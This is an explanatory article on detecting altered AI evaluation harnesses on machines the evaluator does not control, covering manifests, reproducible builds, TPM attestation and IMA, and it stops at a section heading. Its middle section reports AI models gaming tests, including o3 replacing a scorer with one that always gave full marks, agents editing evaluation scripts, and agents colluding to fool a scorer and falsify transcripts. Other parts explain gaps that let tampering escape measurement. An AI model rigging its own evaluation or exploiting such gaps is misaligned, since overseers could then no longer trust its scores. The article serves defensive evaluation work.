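# Detecting tampered evaluation code on machines the evaluator does not control

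## Who can alter a test that runs on someone else's machine

Detecting tampered evaluation code is a computer security problem that arises when an outside organisation tests an AI model on hardware it does not own. The organisation sends its test software to a computer that belongs to the model's developer or a cloud company, and later receives a score. It then has to work out remotely whether the code that produced the score was the code it wrote. Security engineers have three main tools for this. In remote attestation, the distant machine sends signed fingerprints of its software. Code-integrity checks compare a program with a known good copy, and runtime monitoring watches a program as it runs.

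The *evaluator* designs the test and needs to trust its result. The *host* owns or administers the machine. The *evaluation harness* is the software that sends test items to the model, collects and scores the answers, and writes the log. Much the same worry about tampering applies to *safety tooling*, software that filters, monitors or logs a model in use, because it also runs on the host's machine while outsiders such as regulators rely on it.

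### Why the evaluator rarely owns the machine

The problem mostly goes away with an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download, because the evaluator can run everything on its own machines. Companies guard the weights of proprietary models far more closely. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to the massive investment and valuable intellectual property the weights embody, and to the dangerous capabilities they may carry. Some evaluators, mostly those with close ties to the developer, do get direct access for high-stakes work. But Trask and colleagues know of no outside evaluator who has received a plain copy of frontier weights in order to keep a benchmark secret.

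Evaluators usually avoid this problem by using an API, an online interface that takes prompts and returns answers, so the harness can stay on their own computers. However, the developer then receives every question in plain text, and questions that leak into later training runs inflate later scores.

An API also gives a rather shallow view of the model. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, sort access into levels, from black-box (prompts and outputs only) to white-box (full access). The level just below white-box, which they call "de facto white-box", lets the evaluator run arbitrary processes on the system without copying its parameters. In practice, the evaluator sends code to wherever the parameters are. They would prefer evaluators to work on site, but judge this unfeasible for now, partly because states may treat foreign inspectors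 as spies or a threat to sovereignty.

When the harness runs on the host's machine, alongside the model, the evaluator gets deeper access to the model and, with suitable hardware, can keep the questions secret. But the host then has physical and administrative control of the harness.

### What lies underneath a running program

A *process* is a running program with its own memory. The *kernel* is the core of the operating system. It allocates memory and processor time and handles access to disks and networks. The processor separates processes from the kernel through *privilege levels*. Ordinary processes run at a low level, where the hardware blocks them from accessing each other's memory, and the kernel runs at a higher level.

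A lower layer of software can alter what runs above it. To read a file, the scoring program makes a *system call*, a request to the kernel, which copies the file's contents into the program's memory. The program cannot check the disk independently, so it works with whatever the kernel supplies. Cloud servers usually add a *hypervisor*, software beneath the kernel that divides one physical machine into several virtual machines, each with its own kernel. Unless special hardware prevents it, the hypervisor can read and change the memory of every virtual machine it runs.

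The *trusted computing base*, or TCB, is all the hardware, firmware and software whose failure would make the evidence worthless. "Trusted" here means that the evaluator must rely on these parts, whether or not they deserve it. For a harness on an ordinary rented server, the TCB includes the harness itself, its libraries, the kernel, the hypervisor, the firmware, the processor and, in effect, everyone who has an administrator's password.

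A *hash* function H turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, 256 bits in the common SHA-256 standard. The same file always gives the same string, and changing one character gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same SHA-256 hash, so if H(file received) = H(file written), the evaluator can treat the two files as identical.

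To make a *digital signature* σ on a message *m*, the owner of a private key *sk* computes σ = Sign(*sk*, *m*). Anyone with the matching public key *pk* can run Verify(*pk*, *m*, σ), which succeeds only if that private key signed exactly that message.

Hashes and signatures establish little when the host produces them. A host that wants to deceive can run an altered scorer, compute the hash of the genuine one and sign that hash. The signature will still verify, because it shows which key was used to sign the message and that nobody changed the message afterwards, but not whether the message is true. This limitation explains the interest in keys that the host cannot use at will.

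### What each party wants and can do

The evaluator wants a score that reflects the model, and usually wants to keep the test items secret so they remain useful. It writes the harness and can refuse to endorse a result, but it can inspect the machine only through channels that somebody else built.

The host may be the developer, a cloud company, or one firm in both roles, as Google was in the 2026 pilot that Trask and colleagues describe. A developer wants to protect its weights and usually has a commercial interest in a favorable score. Trask and colleagues cite the finding that one frontier lab tested 27 private model variants on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, and published the top scorer. That was selective reporting rather than code tampering, but the incentive is the same. A cloud company has less stake in the score but as much control over the machine. In principle, it could claim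 to run the program a customer requested, run a different one, and return false results.

The threat can also arise without the company intending it. Tlaie and Farrell's list of dangers to remote evaluations includes a contractor with a grudge, careless handling of credentials, and a state-backed intruder who manipulates the evaluation. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) assume a privileged attacker who can copy the machine's memory, roll a virtual machine back to an earlier state, and infer secrets from side effects such as timing. They also mention mistakes, such as mixing up audit results or deploying the wrong version of a model. Such mistakes can give the evaluator the same wrong number as fraud would.

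The hardware maker wants customers to trust its chips, and its power comes from manufacturing them. It burns a unique secret into each processor, the chip derives a signing key from that secret, and the maker publishes certificates for the matching public key. Anyone who trusts the certificates can then check that a message came from a genuine chip. Trask and colleagues argue that this makes cheating much harder, since the host and the hardware maker would have to collude. Their argument depends on the two being separate, but in the prototype that Schnabl and colleagues built, Amazon's cloud division both supplied the secure hardware and ran the servers.

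The model under test can also alter the test, but only as far as its access allows. Reinforcement learning can teach a model to reach a high score by any route that works, including routes nobody intended. According to OpenAI, older evaluations treated a model like a chatbot, giving it a prompt and judging its answer, whereas current models can use tools and keep track of information across many steps. A model that can run code on the same machine as the harness has many more ways to reach it than the few available to a model that can only return text.

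### The parts of a harness

NIST, the US standards institute, describes AI evaluations as benchmarks of tasks combined with automatic grading functions. A working harness also needs everything that connects the two. For example, a safety test might ask 500 questions that each invite a harmful answer. If the model gives a harmful answer to 40 of them, its rate is 8 percent. A scorer altered to mark 20 of those 40 as harmless, with every other verdict unchanged, would report 4 percent. If the developer had promised to hold back any model above 5 percent, this model would pass when it should have failed.

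| Part | What it does | What an alteration would change |
|---|---|---|
| Test items | Supply the 500 questions | Milder questions draw fewer harmful answers, and the score is correct for the wrong test |
| Prompt templates | Wrap fixed text around each question | An extra line urging caution lowers the count, though model and scorer are genuine |
| Libraries | Provide shared code for jobs such as reading files and comparing text | A false comparison routine changes verdicts while the scorer's own file stays intact |
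| Model endpoint | Gives the address where the harness reaches the model | The questions go to a more cautious model than the one the public will use |
| Scorer | Labels each answer and adds up the labels | 40 harmful answers become 20 |
| Log | Records questions, answers and verdicts | An edited record hides any of the other changes, or carries a false total of its own |

*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) covers most of these dangers, although its design serves a quite different purpose. Its threat list includes altered submissions, a substituted model or marking rubric, scores that an insider changes before the system records them, and a cloud operator who reads memory from the hypervisor.

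A figure of 4 percent is not suspicious by itself, because scores also vary without tampering. Schnabl and colleagues used 500 prompts per benchmark. On a toxicity benchmark, the same compressed model produced toxic output at rates of 2.4, 2.0 and 1.7 percent on three machine set-ups, and they attributed the differences to randomness in how a model generates text.

Where a scorer runs matters as much as its code. *Who Grades the Agent?* (Houlamy, Favretto et al., 2026) compares several frameworks for testing coding agents, which are models that write and run software. Inspect AI keeps its scorers outside the sandbox, the isolated environment where the agent works, but a scorer that has to run the agent's code typically does so inside that sandbox. The harness for SWE-bench, a set of software repair tasks, starts a fresh environment but reads the result from a test log that the agent's code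 can influence. METR's Task Standard runs the scoring code in the agent's environment and uses separate user accounts to isolate the two. In all three, an unaltered scorer can still base its results on files or programs that the agent could have changed.

The log needs particular care because everyone who later uses the results depends on it. NIST notes that sharing transcripts makes it easier for third parties to spot cheating and confirm that conditions were consistent, but they can do this only if the log accurately records what happened.

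Safety tools have similar parts. A filter that blocks dangerous requests, for example, has a classifier, a threshold above which it blocks, a connection that routes traffic through it, and a log of its decisions. Raising the threshold lets more requests through, and rerouting the traffic bypasses the classifier without changing it. A harness may run for an afternoon, but a filter runs for months, and somebody could alter it at any point in that time.

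### Five ways to get from 40 to 20

The 500-question test can go wrong by many routes, and five of them cover most of what a defence has to deal with.

- **(A) A file edited on disk.** Before the run, someone opens the scorer's file, loosens the rule for what counts as harmful, and saves it.
- **(B) A library inserted at start-up.** The scorer's file stays exactly as the evaluator wrote it. As the process starts, it also loads an extra library, and a routine in that library takes the place of a genuine one.
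- **(C) Code changed in memory after start-up.** The files are genuine and so is the program as it first loads. Someone then changes the running copy.
- **(D) False answers from the kernel.** The scorer is genuine on disk and in memory. When it requests the file of model answers, a modified kernel returns a version in which 20 harmful answers have turned into refusals. The scorer counts what it receives, correctly, and reports 20.
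- **(E) A change made by the model under test.** The model uses access that the evaluator or the host gave it. A pure question-and-answer test hardly allows this, so suppose that some of the 500 questions let the model run code, and that its code can reach the scorer or the log.

A host with full administrative control can make alterations A to D, and so can an insider or intruder who gains the same control. In E, a model makes the alteration, but the method may be the same. For example, a model that rewrites the scorer's file does what the host does in A, though it gets to the file by its own route.

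### Documented interference with scoring

Almost all the public evidence concerns E. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, a research organisation that tests frontier models, describes runs in which models altered tests or scoring code. In one run, OpenAI's o3 was working on a programming contest task and replaced the evaluator with a stand-in that always gave full marks. It did this inside the running program, so E can take the form of C. METR found cheating of some kind in 0.7 percent of o3's runs on HCAST, a large task suite. Cheating was more than 43 times as common on another suite, RE-Bench. METR suggests that one possible reason for the gap is that the model could see the whole scoring function on RE-Bench.

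*RewardHackingAgents* (Atinafu and Cohen, 2026) reports a higher rate. Atinafu and Cohen gave agents built on small open models three machine-learning tasks, with the evaluation script in a folder the agents could edit. In about half the runs, the agents tried to change the script or the way it reported results, though nobody had told them to. The experiment pooled two agent designs in equal numbers and the rate was 0.5 for both underlying models, so one design may account for all the attempts. A more transferable finding is that tampering stopped affecting the result when the score was computed from a clean copy outside the agent's reach, although the median run took 25 to 31 percent longer.

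Older graders also do badly against deliberate attacks. Houlamy and colleagues had coding agents devise attacks on tasks from two existing benchmarks, and the benchmarks' own graders accepted 230 of the 429 attacks. The log is also vulnerable. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI agents worked together in July 2026 on ways to fool an automated scorer, and investigators found falsified passages in roughly 7 percent of the transcripts they evaluated.

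How much can cheating move a headline number? In June 2026 METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol through an API and tried to estimate its 50 percent time horizon, the length of task, measured in skilled human working time, that a model completes half the time. Counting cheating as failure gave about 11.3 hours. Counting it as success gave more than 270 hours, and leaving those runs out gave 71 hours with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400. METR considers none of these a robust measurement. (OpenAI had the right to review the post before publication. METR reports that the review changed none of its conclusions.)

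In one of METR's examples, the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal a hidden test suite. In another, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. Neither method requires changing the scorer, so a check that found every line of the harness intact could have passed such a run. The gap between 11.3 and 270 should therefore not be read as the effect of altered scoring code.

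AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, found attempted cheating in every model it tested for the behaviour. The Decoder reports rates on AISI's cyber tasks from 7.8 percent of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1 percent for GPT-5.4. The same caution applies to these figures, because AISI counts all out-of-scope actions, and tampering with a scorer would be only one kind.

A web search and a search of research preprints turned up no documented case of a host altering an outside evaluator's harness. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) mentions the closest incident, in which the algorithm under study changed without notice during the 2020 Facebook polarization study. That changed what the researchers were measuring, not their own instruments. The lack of documented cases is weak reassurance, because an evaluator who receives a result from a machine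 it cannot inspect would not know of any tampering to report.

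## Fixing what the unaltered code should be

An evaluator can tell that a file has changed only if it knows what the file contained before. Before the 500-question test runs, the evaluator and the host therefore have to agree on the hash that each unaltered part of the harness should produce, called its reference value. Without that agreement, the evaluator might later show that the scorer on the host's disk differs from its own copy, and the host could reply that this was the version it received. A signed and dated list of the hashes, called a *manifest*, settles the dispute.

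### Building a manifest

Suppose the harness has 512 files. The 500 questions are in one file each, and the other 12 files include the scorer, the prompt template and the configuration.

1. **Hash each file.** The evaluator computes hᵢ = H(rᵢ, pathᵢ, contentᵢ) for every file. The path is there so that nobody can swap two files unnoticed. The random string rᵢ protects the secrecy of short questions, because without it someone could guess a question, hash the guess and see whether it matches.
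2. **Combine the hashes.** The evaluator hashes them in pairs, H(h₁, h₂), H(h₃, h₄) and so on, which leaves 256 hashes. It pairs those again, and after nine rounds a single hash R remains. This structure is a *Merkle tree* and R is its *root*. A change to any file therefore changes every hash above it, up to R.
3. **Sign the root.** The evaluator computes σ = Sign(*sk*, R). The host should sign too, since it supplies some of the parts, such as the model's weights.
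4. **Publish the root.** R and σ go into a *transparency log*, a public record that accepts new entries but no deletions or edits. After that, neither side can bring out a different manifest once it has seen the score. These logs are usually Merkle trees themselves, so anyone who kept yesterday's root can check that today's log still contains all of yesterday's entries.

A tree is not strictly necessary. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a format for AI models that uses a plain list of files and hashes with one signature over the whole list. A tree, however, lets the evaluator prove that one item belongs to the test without revealing the rest. To show a regulator that a particular scorer belongs to the published test, the evaluator hands over the scorer, its random string and nine other hashes totalling 288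 bytes. The regulator can then recompute the path up to R without seeing any of the questions.

The evaluator should check every file, even though a tree makes it possible to check only a sample. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, apply a standard formula for the odds. If someone has altered *m* of *N* parts and the checker opens *k* at random, the chance of finding an alteration is 1 − C(N−m, k)/C(N, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. For a single altered file this is k/N, so opening 50 of the 512 files would find the altered scorer about 10 percent of the time. The evaluator should also reject any file that the manifest does not list.

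After the edit to the scorer's file (alteration A), an honest check of the disk produces a different hash for the scorer and a root that differs from R.

### What the manifest has to cover

The harness's own source code determines only part of the score. Incomplete coverage is perhaps the most likely way for this kind of check to fail, according to Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, because an adversary can exploit it without breaking the hash function. An audit of one deployed system did find settings that its measurements left out. For the 500-question test, a complete manifest would also need to record:

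- every library the harness uses, and every library those libraries use, each with an exact version and hash. A rule such as "version 2.0 or later" can bring in different code a week later;
- the interpreter, which is the program that executes the harness's code, and the operating system image beneath it;
- configuration files and start-up options, including what happens when a question produces an error instead of an answer;
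- environment settings, such as memory limits, time limits and the variables that the operating system passes to a new process. Some of these can make a program load an extra library, as in alteration B;
- prompt templates. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* compares four public implementations of GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice questions, and each words its instructions differently;
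- the version of the scorer, and if the scorer asks a second language model to judge the answers, that model's exact version and prompt as well;
- the model's weights in the form that actually runs, plus its chat template, the fixed text that the serving software wraps around a conversation. Liu and Tsai cite work that hides a backdoor in the template and leaves the weights untouched;
- sampling settings, such as the temperature (which controls how random the answers are) and the maximum answer length.

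The host can hash secret weights itself and give the evaluator only the hash. If it does so honestly, the evaluator can tell whether two runs used the same weights, though not whether the public will get them.

Suppose the manifest covers everything on this list except the maximum answer length, which the host sets in an environment variable. With a generous limit, the model gives 40 harmful answers, 20 of which open with a long warning before the dangerous instructions. If the host sets a short limit, those 20 answers stop in the middle of the warning. The scorer correctly labels the shortened answers harmless, and the measured rate of harmful answers falls from 8 percent to 4, even though every hash in the manifest still matches.

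Something like this already happens by accident. When Epoch AI ran open models through different commercial providers, some providers cut answers off before they reached the advertised length.

Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) measures how much one such setting, the resource limit, can change a score. Anthropic ran Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of tasks in which a model works at a computer's command line. The runs used six resource settings, with the same model, harness and tasks. The success rate was 6 percentage points higher with no limit than with the strictest one. Some of the gain came from fewer crashes, but generous limits also let the model use heavier methods that would otherwise have run out of memory. A plain question-and-answer test would not show this effect.

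Terminal-Bench already listed recommended memory and processor limits for each task, but this did not prevent the discrepancy. Anthropic's system stopped a task as soon as it exceeded a limit, while the official leaderboard's system allowed brief overruns. A manifest therefore has to specify both the limit and how the host should enforce it. Terminal-Bench has since used Anthropic's method to recalibrate its limits in version 4.0.

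Some omissions do less damage. When Epoch AI varied the prompt and temperature for one model on GPQA-Diamond, average scores ranged from 74 to 80 percent, but the benchmark had too few questions to distinguish that spread from chance.

### Why the hash of a binary says little

If the scorer is a Python script, the evaluator can read the text that the interpreter executes, so a hash of that text identifies code the evaluator can check. But the interpreter, many libraries and much of the model's serving software arrive as *binaries*, which are machine code compiled from source code. A hash identifies a binary but does not show what it does or whether it was compiled from the source code the evaluator reviewed.

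Reproducible builds close this gap. *Lila* (2026) defines a build as reproducible if the same source code in the same software environment gives a bit-for-bit identical binary on any machine and at any time. An outsider can then compile the published source and compare hashes. Trask and colleagues point out that a single honest rebuilder can expose a substituted binary by publishing a mismatch, but in their own pilot, outsiders could not reproduce some of the builds.

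Ordinary builds often fail this test for mundane reasons, such as a compiler writing the date or a folder name into its output, or processing files in a different order. Debian, a Linux distribution, has removed most such differences after a decade of work, and Liu and Tsai report that over 96 percent of its packages passed its rebuild tests for one release.

Python, the language of many evaluation tools, is much further behind. In *No Snake Oil*, Dietrich and White (2026) tried to rebuild 10,449 releases of popular Python packages with two automated tools. The first tool produced a package for 68 percent of the releases, but only 15.4 percent of those packages matched the published file byte for byte. The second produced a package for 57 percent, of which 19.1 percent matched. Each tool therefore reproduced roughly one release in ten exactly. The rate for a harness is probably lower, since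 the study left out packages with compiled components, which are harder to rebuild.

Most of the mismatches look harmless. A typical one is a metadata file that names a different version of the packaging tool. When Dietrich and White ignored such differences, they could accept 60.2 and 78.9 percent of the rebuilds that demonstrably started from the right source. The evaluator would still have to investigate the rest by hand. Reproducibility helps only if somebody rebuilds the code, and *Reproducible Builds for Quantum Computing* (2025) notes that very few independent verifiers exist.

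Model weights have a similar problem. Many models run in *quantised* form, which saves memory by storing each weight in fewer bits, and a signature on the original weights does not cover the smaller file. Liu and Tsai examined 198 of the most downloaded repositories of quantised models and found none that disclosed everything an outsider would need to rebuild the files exactly. They then tried to rebuild eight files from four of the repositories. Using only the published information, they reproduced one. They reproduced seven after adding two missing details, which were the precision used for each part of the model and a compiler setting that affects how the processor rounds numbers. So the main obstacle was poor record-keeping, at least for the recent open models they tried.

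### The compiler could be lying too

Rebuilding from source still requires trusting the compiler. In his 1984 Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Ken Thompson described a compiler binary with two hidden rules. When it compiles the login program, it inserts a backdoor. When it compiles a clean copy of its own source code, it inserts both rules into the new compiler. The attacker can then delete the rules from the source, and every later compiler built from this one will still contain them. Reproducible builds do not catch this, because everyone who uses the infected compiler gets the same infected binary and their hashes match.

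David A. Wheeler proposed a reply, *diverse double-compiling*, in 2005. In this description, A is the suspect compiler, S is its published source code, and compiling S with A is assumed to produce an exact copy of A. The tester also needs a compiler T from an unrelated origin.

1. The tester compiles S with T. The result, X = T(S), differs from A byte for byte because T generates machine code in its own way, but X should behave as S specifies.
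2. The tester compiles S again, this time with X, to get Y = X(S).
3. The tester compares Y with A. If A faithfully implements S, then X and A translate code identically, so Y and A should be the same file. Thompson's hidden rules would appear in A and not in Y.

The method fails if T contains the same trap. A match also shows only that A corresponds to S, so somebody still has to read S. *Reproducible Builds and Insights from an Independent Verifier for Arch Linux* (2025) favours *bootstrappable builds*, which construct the whole chain of compilers from a starting program small enough for people to inspect. For the 500-question test, a corrupted compiler is unlikely, because a host that wants the count to fall from 40 to 20 has far easier ways to do it.

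### Build records and signatures

When nobody can rebuild a binary, the evaluator can fall back on *build provenance*, a signed record of how the binary was built. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is the main framework for these records. According to *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026), an SLSA record lists the builder, instructions, parameters, environment variables and dependency hashes in a standard format called in-toto. The evaluator checks the signature, then checks that the record points to the source code the evaluator reviewed.

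This means trusting a build service instead of relying on a test that anyone can repeat. GitHub Actions, which builds software automatically, is a common choice, but attackers hijacked the Actions workflow of ultralytics, a widely used computer-vision package, and added a cryptocurrency miner to its published files. A record stating that this workflow had built those files would have been true. Records can also mislead without an attack. For version 1.5.2 of a package called freezegun, Dietrich and White found that the record pointed to the code that triggered the release process, not to a later edit that updated the version number, so the rebuild came out as version 1.5.1.

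Signing has become easier. Developers used to guard a private key for years and could lose or leak it. Sigstore, a free signing system, checks the developer's login to an existing account and issues a one-time certificate. Sigstore's transparency log, Rekor, records the certificate and the signature. According to *Why Johnny Adopts Identity-Based Software Signing* (2025), verifiers consult the log to confirm who signed.

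The same tools now exist for AI models. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, released version 1.0 of its model-signing library in April 2025 (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*, 2025). One signature can cover weights, configuration files and datasets, so the format could hold much of a harness manifest. NVIDIA says in *Model Signature Verification* that it signs every model in its NGC catalogue, and OpenSSF describes a prototype that automatically signs models uploaded to Kaggle, Google's model-sharing site. *Sentry* (2025) warns that attackers can alter a model at several stages between training and use, so a check at download is not enough.

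The signed manifest cannot cover evaluation logs, because they do not exist yet when the parties sign it. If the log is signed only after the run, the host could edit it first. The harness can instead chain the entries as it writes them, using a hash function H: cᵢ = H(cᵢ₋₁, entryᵢ). If the host sends the latest value to the evaluator after every 50 questions, it cannot change an answer from an earlier batch without contradicting a value it has already sent. The chain does not detect entries that were false when the harness wrote them.

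### Whose machine computes the hash

The evaluator cannot see the host's disk, so it has to ask the host for the current hashes. A dishonest host can copy R from the public log. The evaluator can prevent this by sending a fresh random number *n* and asking for H(n, all files), which the host cannot have computed in advance. But the host can still hash an unaltered copy of the harness with *n* while it runs the altered scorer.

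The manifest is still useful against alteration A when nobody is faking the reported hash. It catches a scoring rule that a staff member loosened while debugging and forgot to restore, last month's version sent to a machine by mistake, and changes by an intruder who edited the scorer but not the checking software. If the host intends to deceive, a matching hash is only the host's claim, unless it comes from hardware that signs its own measurements with a key the host cannot use.

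## Measured boot and remote attestation

Most modern servers contain a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), which is either a security chip or an equivalent function in the processor's firmware. It holds a key that even the machine's administrator cannot normally copy, and uses it to sign *measurements*, which are hashes of code or data taken as the machine loads them. An evaluator who trusts the TPM's maker can therefore check remotely what a server loaded without trusting the host.

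### From firmware to kernel

When a server starts, firmware on the circuit board loads a boot loader, which loads the kernel. In *measured boot*, each stage hashes the next one and sends the hash to the TPM before handing over control. Measured boot only keeps a record, while a separate feature, secure boot, stops the machine from starting software that lacks an approved signature.

The TPM stores the hashes in *platform configuration registers*, or PCRs. A typical server has 24. Software cannot write a value of its choice into the registers that record the boot. It can only *extend* them:

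PCR_new = H(PCR_old ‖ measurement)

The registers that record the boot process start at zero and return to zero only when the machine restarts. Real machines spread this record over several registers, but one is enough for an example. Let m₁, m₂ and m₃ be the hashes of the unaltered firmware, boot loader and kernel, and let ‖ mean joining two strings end to end.

1. The first code to run measures the firmware: P₁ = H(0 ‖ m₁).
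2. The firmware measures the boot loader: P₂ = H(P₁ ‖ m₂).
3. The boot loader measures the kernel: P₃ = H(P₂ ‖ m₃).

Suppose the host has installed an altered boot loader with hash m₂′. The firmware measures the loader before it runs, so the register already holds P₂′ = H(P₁ ‖ m₂′) when the altered code takes over. That code can send the TPM any value, but to hide its own entry it would need an x for which H(P₂′ ‖ x) = P₃. The best known way to find one is guessing, which would take around 2²⁵⁶ attempts. Sending the genuine m₂ afterwards doesn't help, because it adds a third entry and leaves the second in place.

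The altered boot loader can still load a modified kernel and falsely report m₃, which makes the final value H(P₂′ ‖ m₃). This value is still wrong because it is computed from P₂′. A stage that reports false measurements can therefore falsify every entry after its own, but it cannot remove its own entry if the stage before it reported correctly.

Nothing measures the first boot code before it runs, so the evaluator has to trust it. Manufacturers usually protect it by making it read-only or by having the processor check its signature.

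TPMs protect less well against a machine's owner, who has physical access, than against malware. In 2007 Bernhard Kauer showed that someone could reset certain separate TPM chips while the processor kept running. This returned the registers to zero, so software could then send in the measurements of a genuine boot. A TPM inside the processor has no exposed wires to attack in this way, though researchers have extracted secrets from some of those too.

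### One attestation exchange

RFC 9334, a 2023 document from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), names the parties in remote attestation. The *attester* is the machine that produces evidence about itself, the *verifier* assesses that evidence, and the *relying party* acts on the result. In the 500-question test, the host's server is the attester, and the evaluator can be both verifier and relying party. A regulator who later accepts the score is also a relying party. If the host runs the verifier, the evaluator still has to trust the host.

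A typical exchange with a TPM goes as follows.

1. The verifier sends a *nonce*, a fresh random number n.
2. Software on the server passes n to the TPM with a list of registers. The TPM hashes their contents and signs the result together with n. This signed message is a *quote*. The signing key, or attestation key, works only on messages of this kind that the TPM has composed itself, so the host cannot use it to sign an invented quote.
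3. The server returns the quote and an *event log*, an ordinary file that lists every measurement in order.
4. The verifier checks that the attestation key belongs to a genuine TPM. The maker's certificate covers a different key, the endorsement key, which can decrypt but usually cannot sign. The verifier therefore encrypts a random secret so that only a TPM holding both keys can recover it. It needs to do this only once per machine.
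5. The verifier checks the signature and confirms that the quote contains n, so the quote cannot be an old one.
6. The verifier starts from zero and applies the extend rule to each entry in the event log. The result should match the signed registers. The log needs no protection of its own, because any edit would change the result.
7. The verifier compares each entry with its reference value.

If a log passes step 6 but fails step 7, the record is accurate but the server loaded something unexpected, which may just be a firmware update the evaluator hasn't heard about. The quote also includes a count of restarts, so the verifier can detect a reboot between two quotes.

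After all seven steps, the evaluator knows which kernel the server started with, but nothing yet about the scorer.

### Adding the harness to the record

The Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA), part of the Linux kernel, continues the chain to individual files. When the kernel opens or runs a file that IMA's policy covers, IMA hashes the file, adds the hash and path to a list, and extends PCR 10. If the file system reports a later change, IMA measures the file again at the next use. The verifier checks the list the same way it checks the boot log.

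Under one built-in policy, IMA measures programs as they start, shared libraries as a process loads them, kernel modules (pieces of code added to a running kernel), and any file that root (the main administrator account) opens for reading. IMA also records a *violation* when one process has a measured file open while another can write to it, since the hash may no longer match the contents. An evaluator should treat a violation involving the harness's files as a failed check.

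Keylime, an open-source system that began at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, automates collecting and comparing the lists. A small agent runs on the server, and a registrar checks the TPM's keys as in step 4. A verifier then requests a fresh quote every few seconds, fetches the new IMA entries and looks them up in a list of permitted hashes. If it finds a hash that isn't on the list, it marks the machine as failed and can alert other systems.

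To use Keylime for the 500-question test, the evaluator would run the verifier and supply hashes for the harness, the interpreter and every library. This would require a second list of hashes made from the same files, because IMA hashes only a file's contents, while each hash in the manifest also covers a path and a random string.

### Why Python code can go unmeasured

Harnesses written in Python create a problem for IMA. When someone runs a Python scorer, the kernel starts only the interpreter, and IMA measures that program. The interpreter then reads the scorer's file, which the kernel treats as data rather than as a program.

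Under the built-in policy described above, IMA would measure the scorer if the harness ran as root, because that policy covers everything root reads. If the harness ran under an ordinary account, as good practice recommends, the list could contain the genuine interpreter but not the altered scorer. Starting the script directly, so that the kernel finds the interpreter, adds the main script to the list but not the modules it imports, which often include the scorer.

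The evaluator can write a broader policy that measures everything the harness's account reads. The measurement list then also includes question files, temporary files and anything else the process opens, so it gets long and many entries have no reference value to compare against. A narrower policy can use security labels to select files that contain code, provided the host cannot change the labels unnoticed.

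The policy also has to cover Python's cached code, or the harness has to run without it. Python saves a compiled copy of each imported module and, by default, uses the source file's date and size to decide whether the copy is current. An altered copy can therefore run while the source file remains genuine.

Linux 6.14, released in March 2025, added a more direct solution, an option called AT_EXECVE_CHECK. An interpreter can use it to find out whether the kernel would allow a file to run as a program, without running the file. IMA treats this check like the start of a program and can measure the file. The release also added two settings that tell interpreters to run only files that pass the check and to reject code typed in by hand.

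However, the kernel cannot force an interpreter to use this feature. The standard Python interpreter did not make the check when the feature came out, so an evaluator who wanted it would have had to supply a modified interpreter. Since version 3.8, Python has had a dedicated function for opening code files, which gives developers one obvious place to add the check. IMA would also measure the modified interpreter, so the evaluator could confirm that the server was using it. Code that never exists as a file, such as text that a program receives over the network and executes, would still leave no entry in IMA's log.

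### What each alteration leaves behind

The table assumes that the TPM and the first boot code are sound, and that the IMA policy covers Python files.

| Alteration | Measured boot alone | Measured boot with IMA |
|---|---|---|
| (A) Scorer's file edited on disk | No trace | The scorer's hash differs from its reference value |
| (B) Library inserted at start-up | No trace | The extra library appears with an unknown hash |
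| (C) Code changed in memory | No trace | No trace of the change itself, though the tool that made it may appear |
| (D) False answers from the kernel | A different kernel hash, if the server started with the modified kernel | Also an unknown kernel module, if that is how the change got in; no trace if someone altered the running kernel through a bug |
| (E) Change by the model under test | No trace | An edited scorer appears when the harness next loads it; changes in memory and edits to the log do not |

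In C, the hash of the tool may not look suspicious. For example, many Linux distributions include a debugger, which can change another program's memory. If the evaluator permits every file in the distribution, the debugger's hash matches its reference value. A short list of only the files the harness needs is safer and easier to maintain.

IMA is part of the kernel, so a modified kernel in D can leave out or invent any entry made after it takes control. The evaluator has to rely on the boot record, where the boot loader wrote the kernel's hash before the kernel ran. If a module modified the kernel, IMA should have recorded that module just before it ran.

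E is also difficult to use in tests of coding agents, because the model writes and runs new programs all the time, and each one adds an unknown hash. Every run will fail unless the evaluator excludes the model's working folders from the policy. But then a program that the model writes in those folders to tamper with the harness also leaves no entry.

### The gap between loading and running

A measurement describes a file at the moment the machine loads it. The program then runs from memory, which can change without the machine loading a new file. Security engineers call this a gap between *time of check* and *time of use*.

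Suppose the server loads the genuine scorer at 9:00 and IMA records its hash. At 9:20 an administrator changes the running copy so that it labels 20 of the 40 harmful answers as harmless. At 10:00 the evaluator sends a new nonce, and the TPM returns a valid quote in which every hash matches. The harness then reports a harmful-answer rate of 4 percent, half the true rate. The nonce proves that the TPM signed the quote after 10:00, but the scorer's hash in that quote was recorded at 9:00, before the change.

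Frequent polling doesn't solve this problem. Keylime can request a quote every few seconds and detect a newly loaded file soon afterwards, but a change in memory adds nothing to the list. Restarting the harness before each batch of questions loads a clean copy, but the host can make the change again.

Load-time measurements can still limit how memory might change. The evaluator could require a system image that has no remote login, no debugger and no way to add kernel modules. If the quote shows that the server started only this image, an administrator has no ordinary way to reach the scorer's memory. The host would have to exploit a bug in the measured software or reach the memory through the hypervisor or the hardware. This works best for small images, because the evaluator has to understand everything in them. A general-purpose server with several administrators will still have many ways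 to reach the memory.

### When a sound machine answers for an altered one

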